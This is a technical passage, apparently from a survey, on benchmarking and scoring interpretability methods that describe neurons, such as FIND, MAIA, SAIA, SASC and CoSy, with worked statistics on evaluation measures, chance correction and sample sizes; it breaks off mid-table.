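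To prevent leaks, a tester can run the neuron on a separate server, give it a random name and provide the method with only inputs and activations. To check for remaining leaks, the tester can do a control run that replaces the neuron's activations with random numbers and leaves everything else unchanged. If the method still names the concept more often than chance, the answer must be coming from something other than the activations.

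Hiding the files doesn't help if the model already learned the answers in training. The papers on FIND, MAIA's neurons and Singh and colleagues' text neurons all print their full lists of concepts, and Schwettmann and colleagues also published transcripts of complete sessions. Models trained later may well have learned from this material. There is no direct evidence that they memorised the labels, but the risk is real because the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested could reproduce parts of a published analysis.

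A model could use its memory of the benchmark in two ways. The FIND paper states that the neuron in folder `f00013` is the one for works of fiction, so a model that remembered this and saw the folder name would need no experiments. Even without seeing the name, a model that recognised the benchmark could enter all 140 concepts as inputs and report the one with the highest activation. This would often work, but the tester would learn nothing about how the model investigates an unfamiliar neuron.

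A tester can check for the first kind of memory by putting a "chess" neuron in folder `f00013`. If the agent answers "works of fiction", it is relying on memory. For the second kind, the tester can compare the published neurons with new ones whose labels have never appeared online. Making a new neuron in FIND only requires typing a new phrase. However, the new concepts must be about as familiar as the old ones, and their neurons must have similar ceilings. Otherwise, a lower score could mean that the new neurons are harder.

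The comparison also needs many neurons. Suppose an agent names 80% of the published concepts and 70% of the new ones. With 50 neurons in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the gap could be chance. With 200 in each, the standard error falls to about 4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The new labels have to stay private afterwards, or future models may learn them too.

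## Scoring descriptions and testing the scores

After a test neuron passes its checks, the tester scores each description, either by comparing it with the ground-truth label or by checking whether it leads to correct answers about particular inputs. Guessing gives a different score under each procedure, so a score of 0.6 may be close to chance or far above it.

| Procedure | What it compares | Score from guessing |
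|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative forced choice | Two descriptions with the label | 0.50 |
| Text similarity | One description with the label | No fixed value |
| FIND's unit test | One description with three inputs | 0.33 |
| Running code | The describer's program with the true function | About 0 |

### Comparing texts

In two-alternative forced choice, a judge sees the label and descriptions from two methods and picks the description closer to the label. Rott Shaham and colleagues used human judges for MAIA's synthetic neurons. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* uses GPT-4, which compares SAIA's description of each classifier ten times with one from a rival method. The score is the share of comparisons that SAIA wins.

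This share shows which method is better but not whether either is good. If the label is "road transport", "animals that pull carts" beats "animals" but still describes the neuron badly. Different results can also produce the same share. A score of 0.6 could mean that one method is clearly better on 60% of neurons and clearly worse on the rest. Or the two methods might tie on 80% of neurons, where the judge in effect picks at random, and the first might win on all the others (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6). Results for each neuron would distinguish these cases.

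Repeating a comparison ten times measures how consistent the judge is, but it doesn't make up for having few neurons. Language models can also favour an answer because of its position, so a tester should show each pair in both orders. If one description is too broad and the other too narrow, such as "transport" and "buses and lorries", the label doesn't determine which is closer, so the result depends on the judge's preference.

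Text similarity is scored one description at a time. Singh and colleagues used two measures for SASC. Accuracy is the share of neurons for which a person judges the description essentially equivalent to the key phrase. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using embeddings that reflect context, and averages the similarities. According to *CoSy*, MILAN's evaluation also used BERTScore, with human annotations in place of known labels.

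Unrelated phrases also get some similarity, so a tester has to measure the chance level, such as by comparing each description with other neurons' labels. If descriptions average 0.70 against their own neurons' labels and 0.60 against other neurons' labels, most of the 0.70 doesn't depend on which neuron is being described. Small words cause errors too. "Road transport except buses" and "road transport including buses" contradict each other, but can get a high similarity score because they differ by only one word.

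A language model that grades the match directly can make similar mistakes. When Schwettmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, it labeled "transportation" and "road transportation" as descriptions of the same function, and rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same rule with an exception for South America.

Oikarinen and colleagues object to comparing texts at all, because a learned neuron may have no single correct description. This objection is weak for a test neuron, whose concept is known.

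### FIND's unit test

Schwettmann and colleagues settled on a test that uses inputs instead. A judge reads the method's description of a concept neuron and picks which of three words fits it best. One word is related to the neuron's concept, and the other two are drawn at random from other neurons' words. For a neuron about Greek mythology, the words might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each neuron gets ten such triplets, and the score is the share of correct picks.

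Suppose a method describes the "road transport" neuron as "transportation". Here is how the description would do on three invented triplets.

| Triplet | Words that fit "transportation" | Chance of a correct pick |
|---|---|---|
| motorway, Athena, GPU | motorway | 1 |
| bus, boat, skiing | bus, boat | 1/2 |
| bus, boat, helicopter | bus, boat, helicopter | 1/3 |

The neuron easily separates "bus" from "boat", but the description doesn't, so the judge has to guess. Given the label instead, the judge would pick correctly every time.

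Triplets like the second and third are uncommon when the distractors are random. At least six of FIND's other 139 single concepts, such as "rail transport", "aircraft" and "sailing", would supply words that fit "transportation" but not "road transport". If the distractors come evenly from the single concepts, about 8% of triplets contain a word from those six, and about 41% of ten-triplet sets contain no such word. "Transportation" would then score about 0.96 on average, almost the same as a perfect description would.

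Schwettmann and colleagues say the unit test is more sensitive than direct grading to differences like this one, because a tester can design triplets to expose them. In this case, the test is more sensitive only if the tester chooses "boat" and "train" as distractors.

Descriptions that are too narrow also pass easily, because the judge can't answer that none of the words fits. "Buses" doesn't cover "motorcycle", but "motorcycle" is still the closest match in the triplet "motorcycle, Athena, GPU".

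For relation functions with an exception, the triplets contain input-output pairs, and two of the ten correct pairs come from the exception. A description that omits the exception should therefore lose at most 0.2. It may lose nothing, because "Peru gives undefined" is still a better match for "maps countries to capitals" than "ruby gives red". Schwettmann and colleagues found that the describers almost always missed the exception, yet their descriptions of these functions scored slightly higher than their descriptions of functions without exceptions. They suggest including more triplets from the exception.

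### Correcting for chance

Suppose the description gives the judge the answer to a share *k* of triplets and the judge guesses on the others. The expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, so *k* = (*s* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = (3*s* − 1)/2

The formula turns a score of 0.33 into 0, 0.60 into 0.40, and 0.80 into 0.70. It assumes that the judge knows either everything or nothing about a triplet. With "bus, boat, skiing", however, the judge can rule out "skiing" and guess between the other two. On a set of such triplets, the judge would average 0.5, which the formula turns into 0.25, even though the description helped with each one.

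If the ceiling is below 1, it replaces the 1 in the denominator. This matters when comparing FIND's judge with people. Schwettmann and colleagues compared them on 25 concept neurons, with three people answering each triplet. GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.66 with the judge and 0.71 with people, while the true descriptions, which set the ceiling, scored 0.992 and 0.975. The corrected scores are 0.50 for the judge and 0.58 for people, so the gap grows from 5 points to about 9. The judge and the people still ranked the neurons similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

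Ten triplets are a small sample for scoring one neuron. In their examples, Schwettmann and colleagues mark scores above 0.33 in green. A judge who guessed every time would get a green mark about 44% of the time, by getting at least four of the ten right. Guessing gets seven or more right only 2% of the time, so seven is a more sensible threshold for showing that a description carries any information.

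### Running the describer's code

If the true function has a formula, the describer can write a program and the tester can run it. For FIND's numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues compare the program *g* with the true function *f* for inputs from −128 to 128, using the normalised squared error:

E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²]

Here E means the average over the inputs. A program that always returns zero gets an error of 1, and an error below 0.1 counts as a success.

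A program can pass the threshold despite a substantial mistake. In one published session, the true function is about 9.7 on the left, falls steeply around *x* = 5.7 and is about 0.7 on the right. GPT-4's program puts the fall between −6 and 0. The program is wrong by as much as 9 between the two falls, but that stretch is only about 5% of the range. With evenly spaced inputs, the normalised error is about 0.04, so the program passes.

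A large constant in the function makes the measure even more lenient. For *f*(*x*) = 100 + 10 sin(*x*), a program that always returns 100 has an error of about 0.005, although it misses all of the variation. Dividing by the variance of *f* instead of its mean square would give this program an error of about 1.

The rule for string functions is stricter and requires the program's output to match exactly on test inputs. Guessing almost never succeeds, and one small bug can make an otherwise correct program fail. GPT-4 scored 0.23 on this measure and 0.82 on the unit test for the same functions. Correcting the 0.82 for chance lowers it only to 0.73, so most of the gap comes from the unit test being more lenient.

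Code would suit an image neuron with an exact formula, such as the one for vertical edges. It would be less useful for "road transport", because no short program can list everything the concept covers.

### Scores that need no label

For a learned neuron, researchers have to use predictive scores, such as the correlation between simulated and real activations in the pipeline of Bills and colleagues. For real activations *a*ᵢ and simulated ones *s*ᵢ on *n* tokens, the correlation is

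*r* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / (*n* σ_*a* σ_*s*)

where *ā* and *s̄* are the means and the σs are the standard deviations. Doubling every simulated activation or adding the same number to each leaves *r* unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right. Guessing gives about 0.

For image neurons, *CoSy* (short for Concept Synthesis) replaces the simulator with an image generator. The procedure has three steps:

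1. Use the description as a prompt to generate a set of pictures.
2. Record the neuron's activation on these and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups of activations are.

The third step uses two measures. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) compares every generated picture with every control picture, and is the share of these pairs in which the generated picture produces the higher activation. Chance level is 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on the generated pictures minus the average on the controls, with the result divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Chance level is about 0.

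For example, the "stripes" neuron from earlier has activations of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.90 on four control pictures, which show a brown bear, a plain shirt, a teapot and a striped shirt, respectively. The description "zebras" yields two pictures with activations of 0.97 and 0.96. The correct description, "stripes", yields a picture of a zebra with an activation of 0.97 and one of an awning with an activation of 0.85.

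| Description | Pairs in the right order | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zebras" | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| "stripes" | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1.52 |

The overly narrow description scores best on both measures. The striped shirt, which is only one of four controls, doesn't lower its score, and zebras happen to activate the neuron more than awnings do.

The checks in *CoSy* don't cover this kind of error. The paper compares true and random class names for the output neurons of ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-18, the true names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random names had 0.47 and −0.11. The measures can therefore separate correct names from unrelated ones, but a random class name is seldom close to the correct one, so the comparison rarely tests descriptions that are almost right.

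The paper also found that output neurons responded slightly more to the generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, though the two ranges largely overlapped. Close-up prompts worked best for objects, while a plain "photo of" prompt worked best for scenes. Using one prompt for every description may therefore favour some concepts over others.

SAIA's predictiveness score tests whether a description can predict both high and low classifier scores. A language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. The pictures meant to score low still show the object but without the attribute, so they are closer to near misses than random photographs are. A threshold divides the classifier's actual scores into "high" and "low", and the predictiveness score is the share of the 20 pictures that match the prediction. Guessing gives 0.5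 on average. For MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues had earlier compared a neuron's average activation on predicted high and low sets.

This exposes a narrow description only if some of the low-scoring prompts show things that the classifier scores highly but the description leaves out. Suppose a classifier scores red buses highly and the description is "red double-decker buses". If the prompt writer changes only the color, so that all ten low pictures show blue double-deckers, the description gets 20 out of 20 (1.00). If the writer instead makes five of them red single-deckers, the classifier scores those five highly and the description gets 15 out of 20 (0.75).

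### A common framework

Neurons with known concepts can show which of these scores are reliable. If a tester knows the right description and deliberately makes it worse, a reliable score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures this way, after showing that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one framework.

In the framework, a vector *a* lists the neuron's activation on each input, and a vector *c* lists whether each input fits the description, as 1 or 0 or as a probability. Almost every evaluation is a function *s*(*a*, *c*). Evaluations differ in the formula for *s*, in the inputs they use, and in whether an entry stands for a whole input or a part of one, such as a pixel or token. They also differ in the source of *c*, which can be people, labelled data, a model, or the assumption that every generated picture fits its prompt and no other picture does.

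Twelve words from the "road transport" session are enough to show how much the formula matters.

| Word | Activation | Fits "road transport" | Fits "transportation" | Fits "cars and buses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bus | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| motorcycle | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| scooter | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bicycle | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| train | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| boat, airplane, helicopter, submarine | 0.00 each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
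| dog, tree | 0.00 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the first five words count as activating the neuron. The F1-score in the next table is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Correlation and MAD use the activations without a cut-off, and MAD here is the plain difference between the two averages.

| Measure | "road transport" | "transportation" | "cars and buses" |
|---|---|---|---|
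| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1-score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Correlation | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| MAD | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

"Transportation" gets a perfect recall score even though it includes boats and helicopters, and "cars and buses" gets a perfect precision score even though it leaves out motorcycles. MAD ranks "cars and buses" above the correct label because dropping "scooter" and "bicycle", which activate the neuron less, raises the average activation of the remaining words. F1 and correlation both rank the correct label first, but they rank the two wrong labels differently because correlation gives less weight to weakly activating words.

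Papers use "recall" for different measures, so anyone comparing them has to check the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activations as the truth and the description as the prediction. Yan and colleagues do the reverse, so their recall is the precision in this table.

### Missing and extra labels

The two tests of Oikarinen and colleagues create these mistakes artificially. The missing labels test makes the description too narrow by removing half of its positive labels at random:

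*c*⁻ᵢ = *c*ᵢ with probability ½, and 0 with probability ½

The extra labels test makes the description too broad. If *m* of the *n* inputs fit the correct description, the test keeps those labels and adds about *m* more at random:

*c*⁺ᵢ = 1 if *c*ᵢ = 1; otherwise 1 with probability *m* / (*n* − *m*)

For each neuron, the researchers average the change in the score over many random draws:

Δ*s* = E[*s*(*a*, *c*±) − *s*(*a*, *c*)]

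Here *c*± stands for whichever altered vector is in use. They rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1 and count how many neurons have a Δ*s* below −0.001. They did this for real neurons in image and language models, and for simulated neurons whose activations match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if the score drops for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. These are some of the results for real neurons:

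| Measure | Score dropped: missing labels | Score dropped: extra labels | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
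| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

AUC in this table measures whether inputs that activate the neuron fit the description better than other inputs do. Inverse AUC, which *CoSy* uses, measures whether inputs that fit the description have higher activations than other inputs do. F1 and intersection over union (IoU) always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

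Most of the failures come from neurons that activate rarely. For example, a description might perfectly match a simulated neuron that activates on one input in 2,000. After the extra labels test, half of the inputs labeled as fitting the description don't activate the neuron. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and correlation to about 0.71. Accuracy falls only to 0.9995, because nearly all of the inputs that don't activate the neuron, which are 1,999 in every 2,000, still have the right label.

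The twelve words show the same effect. "Transportation" is right about seven of them, an accuracy of 0.58. Adding 988 words unrelated to transport raises its accuracy to 0.995 but leaves its F1 at 0.67. On simulated neurons that activated on more than 10% of inputs, every measure Oikarinen and colleagues plotted except recall passed the extra labels test. SAIA's score is plain accuracy, but on a balanced set, so rarity alone doesn't distort it.

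Correlation passes the tests on a random sample but fails on the mixture common in work on language models, where half of the inputs are those that activate the neuron most and half are random. The tests used 25 of each. With so few random inputs, the sample seldom includes one that fits the description without activating the neuron, so the score stays close to recall, as in the "year 2000 and 2001" example of Huang and colleagues. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in highly rated descriptions.

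Generated pictures raise a different problem because *CoSy* treats every control picture as a negative, even those that fit the description, such as the striped shirt among the controls for "stripes". The labels are therefore incomplete even for a perfect description. A measure that ignores missing labels doesn't lower a description's score because of them, but for the same reason it can't detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, then combining them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did. A tester could also have a model label every picture, including the controls.

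Real mistakes, though not random, often have the same form as these artificial ones. A description that names only one concept of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow, and one that omits the condition of a conditional neuron is too broad. When the researchers replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, the results were almost the same. They present the tests as a minimum requirement, so passing them doesn't prove a measure is good.

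### Ranking right and wrong descriptions

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every neuron against every description on a list, then checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than all the incorrect ones. A perfect measure gets 1, and guessing gets close to 0 because almost all the pairs are incorrect.

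Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), the area under the precision-recall curve (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing labels test, probably because an ordinary list contains few wrong descriptions that are narrower versions of the right one. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top-and-random inputs scored 0.66. The class names used as correct answers may be wrong for some output neurons.

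Adding a constant to every activation can change which description has the higher cosine similarity, a weakness that neither test reveals. On the twelve words, cosine similarity is 0.95 for "road transport" and 0.69 for "transportation". If every activation were 1 higher, the figures would be 0.82 and 0.92. Correlation wouldn't change, because it subtracts the mean first. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor choice for neurons like those of Singh and colleagues, whose activations are never positive.

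### Guarantees for recovering the concept

Even with a good measure, an unlucky sample of inputs can make the wrong description look best. Yan and colleagues prove limits on this for methods that pick the highest-scoring concept from a finite list, when the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

Their first theorem concerns the gap between a concept's score on *n* sampled inputs and its true score over the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most *r* for every concept on the list at once. For accuracy and a list of |*C*| concepts,

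*r* = √( ln(2|*C*| / δ) / (2*n*) )

The chosen concept's true score is within 2*r* of the best on the list. A longer list makes *r* larger because more concepts can score well by luck. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.023, so the chosen concept's true score is at most about 0.05 below the best.

That choice could still be the wrong concept. To show that a method recovers the true one, Yan and colleagues add two assumptions. The true concept has to be on the list, and its true score has to exceed every other concept's by some margin Δ. If *r* is no more than Δ/2, luck can't close the gap, and the true concept comes out first with probability at least 1 − δ. For accuracy, this requires

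*n* ≥ 2 ln(2|*C*| / δ) / Δ²

With a margin of 0.05, about 8,500 pictures are enough. But suppose the neuron responds to stripes, one picture in 1,000 shows them, and "striped fur" covers half of those. The descriptions "stripes" and "striped fur" then differ in accuracy by only 0.0005, and the formula requires about 85 million pictures.

Intersection over union needs far fewer pictures. Its score is 1 for "stripes" and 0.5 for "striped fur", so the margin is 0.5 if no other wrong description on the list scores higher. For this measure, *n* counts only the inputs that activate the neuron or fit the description. About 85 such inputs are enough, which takes roughly 85,000 pictures in all. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy settled near its true value fastest. This is little help for rare concepts, because a right and a wrong description have almost the same true accuracy.

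The margin is unknown for a learned neuron, so Yan and colleagues also propose a procedure that returns several candidate concepts. It creates *K* new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement, runs the description method on each, and counts how often each concept ranks first. It then adds concepts to a set, from most to least frequent, until they account for a chosen number of runs, such as 95 out of 100.

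If only five runs out of 100 named a concept outside the set, any concept that won at least six runs must be inside it. This reasoning gives the second theorem's lower bound on the probability that the set contains the true concept, given the probability that a single run errs. The proof relies on the same two assumptions and also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse one collection of pictures. If that collection has no striped shirts, none of the 100 new datasets will have any either, and all 100 runs may agree on "striped fur".

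The tester can satisfy the first assumption for a test neuron by putting the neuron's label on the list, but this makes the test multiple choice. Neither theorem covers an interpretability agent, which writes its answer freely and chooses each input based on earlier results.

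## How description methods have performed and where they fail

Researchers tested SASC, the FIND agents, MAIA and SAIA between 2023 and 2025, using language models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may do better, so the scores don't show how well these methods would work with current ones. In the two tests on text neurons, looking at the wrong inputs lowered scores more than misreading the right ones.

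### SASC on 54 text neurons

Singh and colleagues ran SASC using a February 2023 version of GPT-3. For each neuron, SASC randomly chose 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest activations, and GPT-3 wrote five candidate descriptions of them. For each candidate, GPT-3 then wrote 10 sentences that fit the description and 10 that did not. SASC kept the candidate with the largest increase in average activation from the 10 other sentences to the 10 that fit. Singh and colleagues also ran SASC without this last step to measure what it adds.

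| Setting | SASC | Without the selection step |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from the neuron's own collection | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a random collection | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the activations | 68% | 46% |

The table shows accuracy as judged by a person, averaged over three runs. In the default setting, SASC correctly described about 48 of the 54 neurons. The reported standard error is 3 percentage points, and it would be about 4 if the three runs on a neuron always gave the same result. Either way, the drop of about 20 points in the harder settings is too large to be due to chance.

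Taking the phrases from a random collection lowered SASC's accuracy by 22 points. The neuron and GPT-3 stayed the same, so the change in evidence caused the drop. SASC still recovered two thirds of the labels, probably because a varied collection usually contains a few phrases close to the concept.

The selection step added about 13 points in the first two settings and 22 with noise. The gain was larger with noise partly because Singh and colleagues added noise only while SASC was collecting phrases. With the same noise in the selection step, the difference between two averages of ten sentences would have an error of about 1.3 standard deviations of the activations (3 × √(1/10 + 1/10)). An error that large would probably rank many wrong candidates above right ones.

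Two older approaches did poorly, which shows that the test isn't easy. One, which uses a neuron's gradients to construct text that strongly activates it, identified 9% of the labels. The other, which sorts phrases into 100 topics, reached 11%, even though it was counted as correct if any of the top five words in any of the five best topics matched the label.

Some of SASC's errors are much worse than others. It described the "derogatory" neuron as "negative language and criticism", which a more lenient judge might have accepted. It described the "ungrammatical" neuron as "language", which is almost uninformative. That neuron may not respond to bad grammar at all, and a three-word phrase often can't show whether a sentence is grammatical. Singh and colleagues note that such short phrases also can't reveal patterns that depend on a word's position or on a long context.

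In all three settings, accuracy was higher among SASC descriptions with a high selection score. Someone who uses SASC on neurons without labels could therefore discard the low-scoring descriptions, but this would leave more neurons undescribed.

### Search and reasoning in FIND

Schwettmann and colleagues tested language models in three conditions. In the first, an agent started with no examples and chose all its own inputs. In the second, the model got a fixed list of ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, with the function's outputs, and could not run experiments. In the third, the agent started with this list and then ran its own experiments. The paper labels the second condition "MILAN" because it imitates that method's use of exemplars, but an ordinary language model writes the description.

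The scores come from FIND's unit test, where guessing gives 0.33.

| Functions and condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2, 70B | Llama-2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, own search | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Concepts, fixed list | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Concepts, both | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Relations, own search | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Relations, fixed list | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
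| Relations, both | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

On concept neurons, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it had to search for relevant words and 0.89 when it was given the list. The gap is wider after correcting for chance, with scores of 0.34 and 0.84. GPT-3.5 gained even more, rising from barely above chance on its own to 0.88 with the list and further experiments, almost the same as GPT-4. Two relevant words were enough for GPT-3.5 to name most concepts, so its main problem was finding such words.

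Even an agent that picks words well can have trouble finding the ones that activate a neuron. The "lighthouses" neuron had an average activation of 0.01 on distractors. If that average comes from one word in a hundred activating the neuron fully, 25 random words have only a 22% chance of including such a word (1 − 0.99²⁵). Language models also tend to start with everyday words, and if every word produces zero activation, the results don't help the agent choose which words to try next.

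The list may also have helped simply by containing test answers. Its two related words come from the ten that people supplied for each neuron, and the ten test triplets may use those same words. A description that only repeated the two words would then get two triplets right. Compared with guessing, this would raise the score by at most 0.13 (0.2 × 2/3), well short of GPT-4's gain of 0.33.

Relations depend more on reasoning. Given the same list and the same chance to experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 and GPT-4 scored 0.92. The list alone is also less informative for relations, because two examples can fit several rules. For instance, "France gives Spain" and "Peru gives Chile" fit both "a neighbouring country" and "another country on the same continent". An agent can tell these rules apart by entering "Iceland", which has no land neighbours. This may be why GPT-4 did best when it had examples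 and could also experiment.

GPT-4's scores of 0.78 and 0.74 on relations are too close to rank the two conditions. If scores vary by about 0.3 from one function to the next, an average over 75 functions has a standard error of about 0.035, which is close to the 0.04 difference between the scores. The rise to 0.92 is much larger than the standard error.

### What a high FIND score can hide

The relation score of 0.92 overstates how well the describers did. Of the 75 relation functions, 50 have an exception that the describers almost never found, and missing it hardly lowers the unit test score. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the misses to limited sampling.

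A score of 0.89 on concept neurons could hide a similar failure, because 60 of the 200 neurons have two concepts. Suppose a method describes every single-concept neuron perfectly but names only one concept of each pair. If half of the triplets for a pair test the unnamed concept, the judge has to guess on those. With the judge's ceiling of 0.98, the expected score is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × (½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.33) ≈ 0.88

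This is almost exactly GPT-4's average score. GPT-4 may have missed the second concepts, but the average alone can't show whether it did. A tester should report scores for single and combined neurons separately, and count how many descriptions name both concepts.

Further experiments may have improved the descriptions even though the fixed list scored 0.89 both with and without them. For example, they may have corrected "transportation" to "road transportation", which barely raises the score on the unit test with random distractors.

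### MAIA, MILAN and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA, which ran on GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images. They compared it with MILAN and with eight interpretability researchers who had the same instructions and tools as MAIA. The researchers described a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21, with one person assigned to each. Across all the neurons they described, they needed a median of seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

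Ten judges made each forced-choice comparison. For the label "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials, experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to experts' in 53%.

The paper prints 95% confidence intervals of ±0.0004, ±0.0005 and ±0.001 for these shares, which are far too narrow. For a share *p* of *n* independent judgements, the half-width of the interval is

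1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The comparison with experts had about 210 judgements, which gives an interval of ±0.07. An interval of ±0.001 would need nearly a million judgements. The printed values are similar in size to the squares of the standard errors (about 0.0002, 0.0007 and 0.0012), so a missing square root may explain them.

Even ±0.07 is too narrow, because ten judgements of one neuron aren't independent. If a description is plainly better, most of the judges will pick it, so the tenth judgement adds little to the first nine. If two judges' answers on the same neuron have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ = 1 means that all ten judges always agree. As an illustration, ρ = 0.3 would nearly double the interval's width.

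| Comparison | Share | Neurons | Printed interval | Independent judgements | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA over MILAN | 0.73 | 85 | ±0.0004 | ±0.03 | ±0.06 | ±0.09 |
| Experts over MILAN | 0.83 | 21 | ±0.0005 | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | ±0.16 |
| MAIA over experts | 0.53 | 21 | ±0.001 | ±0.07 | ±0.13 | ±0.21 |

MAIA and the experts both clearly beat MILAN, since neither interval reaches 0.5 even in the last column. The 53% doesn't show whether MAIA or the experts are better, and it is weak evidence that they are equally good, because with ρ = 0.3 the interval runs from 40% to 66%. A tester would need roughly 400 neurons with ten judges each to show that a true share of 53% differs from 50%.

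Experts beat MILAN more often than MAIA did but didn't beat MAIA. However, the experts' share of wins over MILAN comes from 21 neurons and MAIA's from 85, and the two intervals overlap once ρ is above zero. Comparing all three methods on the same 21 neurons would be fairer.

Beating MILAN is also a modest achievement for an agent, because MILAN dates from 2022, works from a fixed set of exemplars and can't run tests. One person wrote each expert description, so a panel that discussed each neuron might have done better.

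Because the published win rates combine monosemantic, polysemantic and conditional neurons, readers can't tell from them whether MAIA found the second concept of the "firework or whisker" neuron or noticed that the "dog, leash" neuron responds only when a leash is present. A description that names only the first concept can still win if MILAN's is worse.

### SAIA and repeated rounds

SAIA differs from MAIA mainly by checking its conclusion and starting another round if the check fails. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* reports results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 130 simulated classifiers.

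The paper compares SAIA with three other methods. The first uses a single pass over the classifier's top exemplars, as MILAN does. The second is a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no check at the end. The third runs ten of these agents and keeps the description with the highest predictive score.

With both strong (α = 0.9) and weaker (α = 0.5) preferences, SAIA's average predictive score rose over the rounds until it exceeded those of all three alternatives and approached the ceiling. The scores from its own check levelled off early with strong preferences, but with weaker ones they started lower, fluctuated in the first rounds and took longer to settle. Most runs stopped after two to four of the ten allowed rounds.

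SAIA's internal check closely resembles the final test, so its lead might come simply from picking descriptions that do well on that kind of test. The ten-agent rival is evidence against this, because it also picks its description by predictive score and still lost. The remaining difference is that SAIA can see which pictures contradicted its conclusion and revise it. For example, it first concluded that a teddy bear classifier gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. The highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its conclusion to child interaction.

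When GPT-4 compared descriptions with the labels, SAIA's lead was smaller. For strong preferences, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over the three rivals in 59%, 60% and 62% of comparisons, and it did so less often for weaker preferences. The reported intervals are ±2 to ±3 percentage points, but they include ten repetitions of the same comparison for each classifier. If GPT-4 always gave the same answer on a repeated pair, the interval would be about ±8 points, and 59% would only just exceed chance.

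Near-ties between many pairs of descriptions could explain why the predictive score rose but the win on meaning was narrow. SAIA might also have found descriptions that predict scores well but don't match the label closely. Counting how many of each method's descriptions state the hidden preference would help distinguish these explanations.

Ten rounds cost about $3, so running SAIA on all 130 classifiers would cost at most about $390. Time is a bigger constraint, because a round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

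### Preferences that go against expectation

SAIA did worse on the counterfactual classifiers, such as one that prefers aprons on men, than on those that follow the stereotype. Because the two groups use the same objects with opposite preferences, the gap suggests that expectations influenced the answers. The paper suggests that the language model's own biases limited which hypotheses SAIA considered. Scores on both groups improved over the rounds.

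An experiment with a tie classifier that scores ties higher when men wear them shows that the image generator can cause the same gap. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found this bias every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because those pictures all got high scores and left SAIA little to compare.

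### Two attributes at once

Ten more classifiers depend on two attributes each. Five give a high score only if both are present and five if either one is.

| Rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
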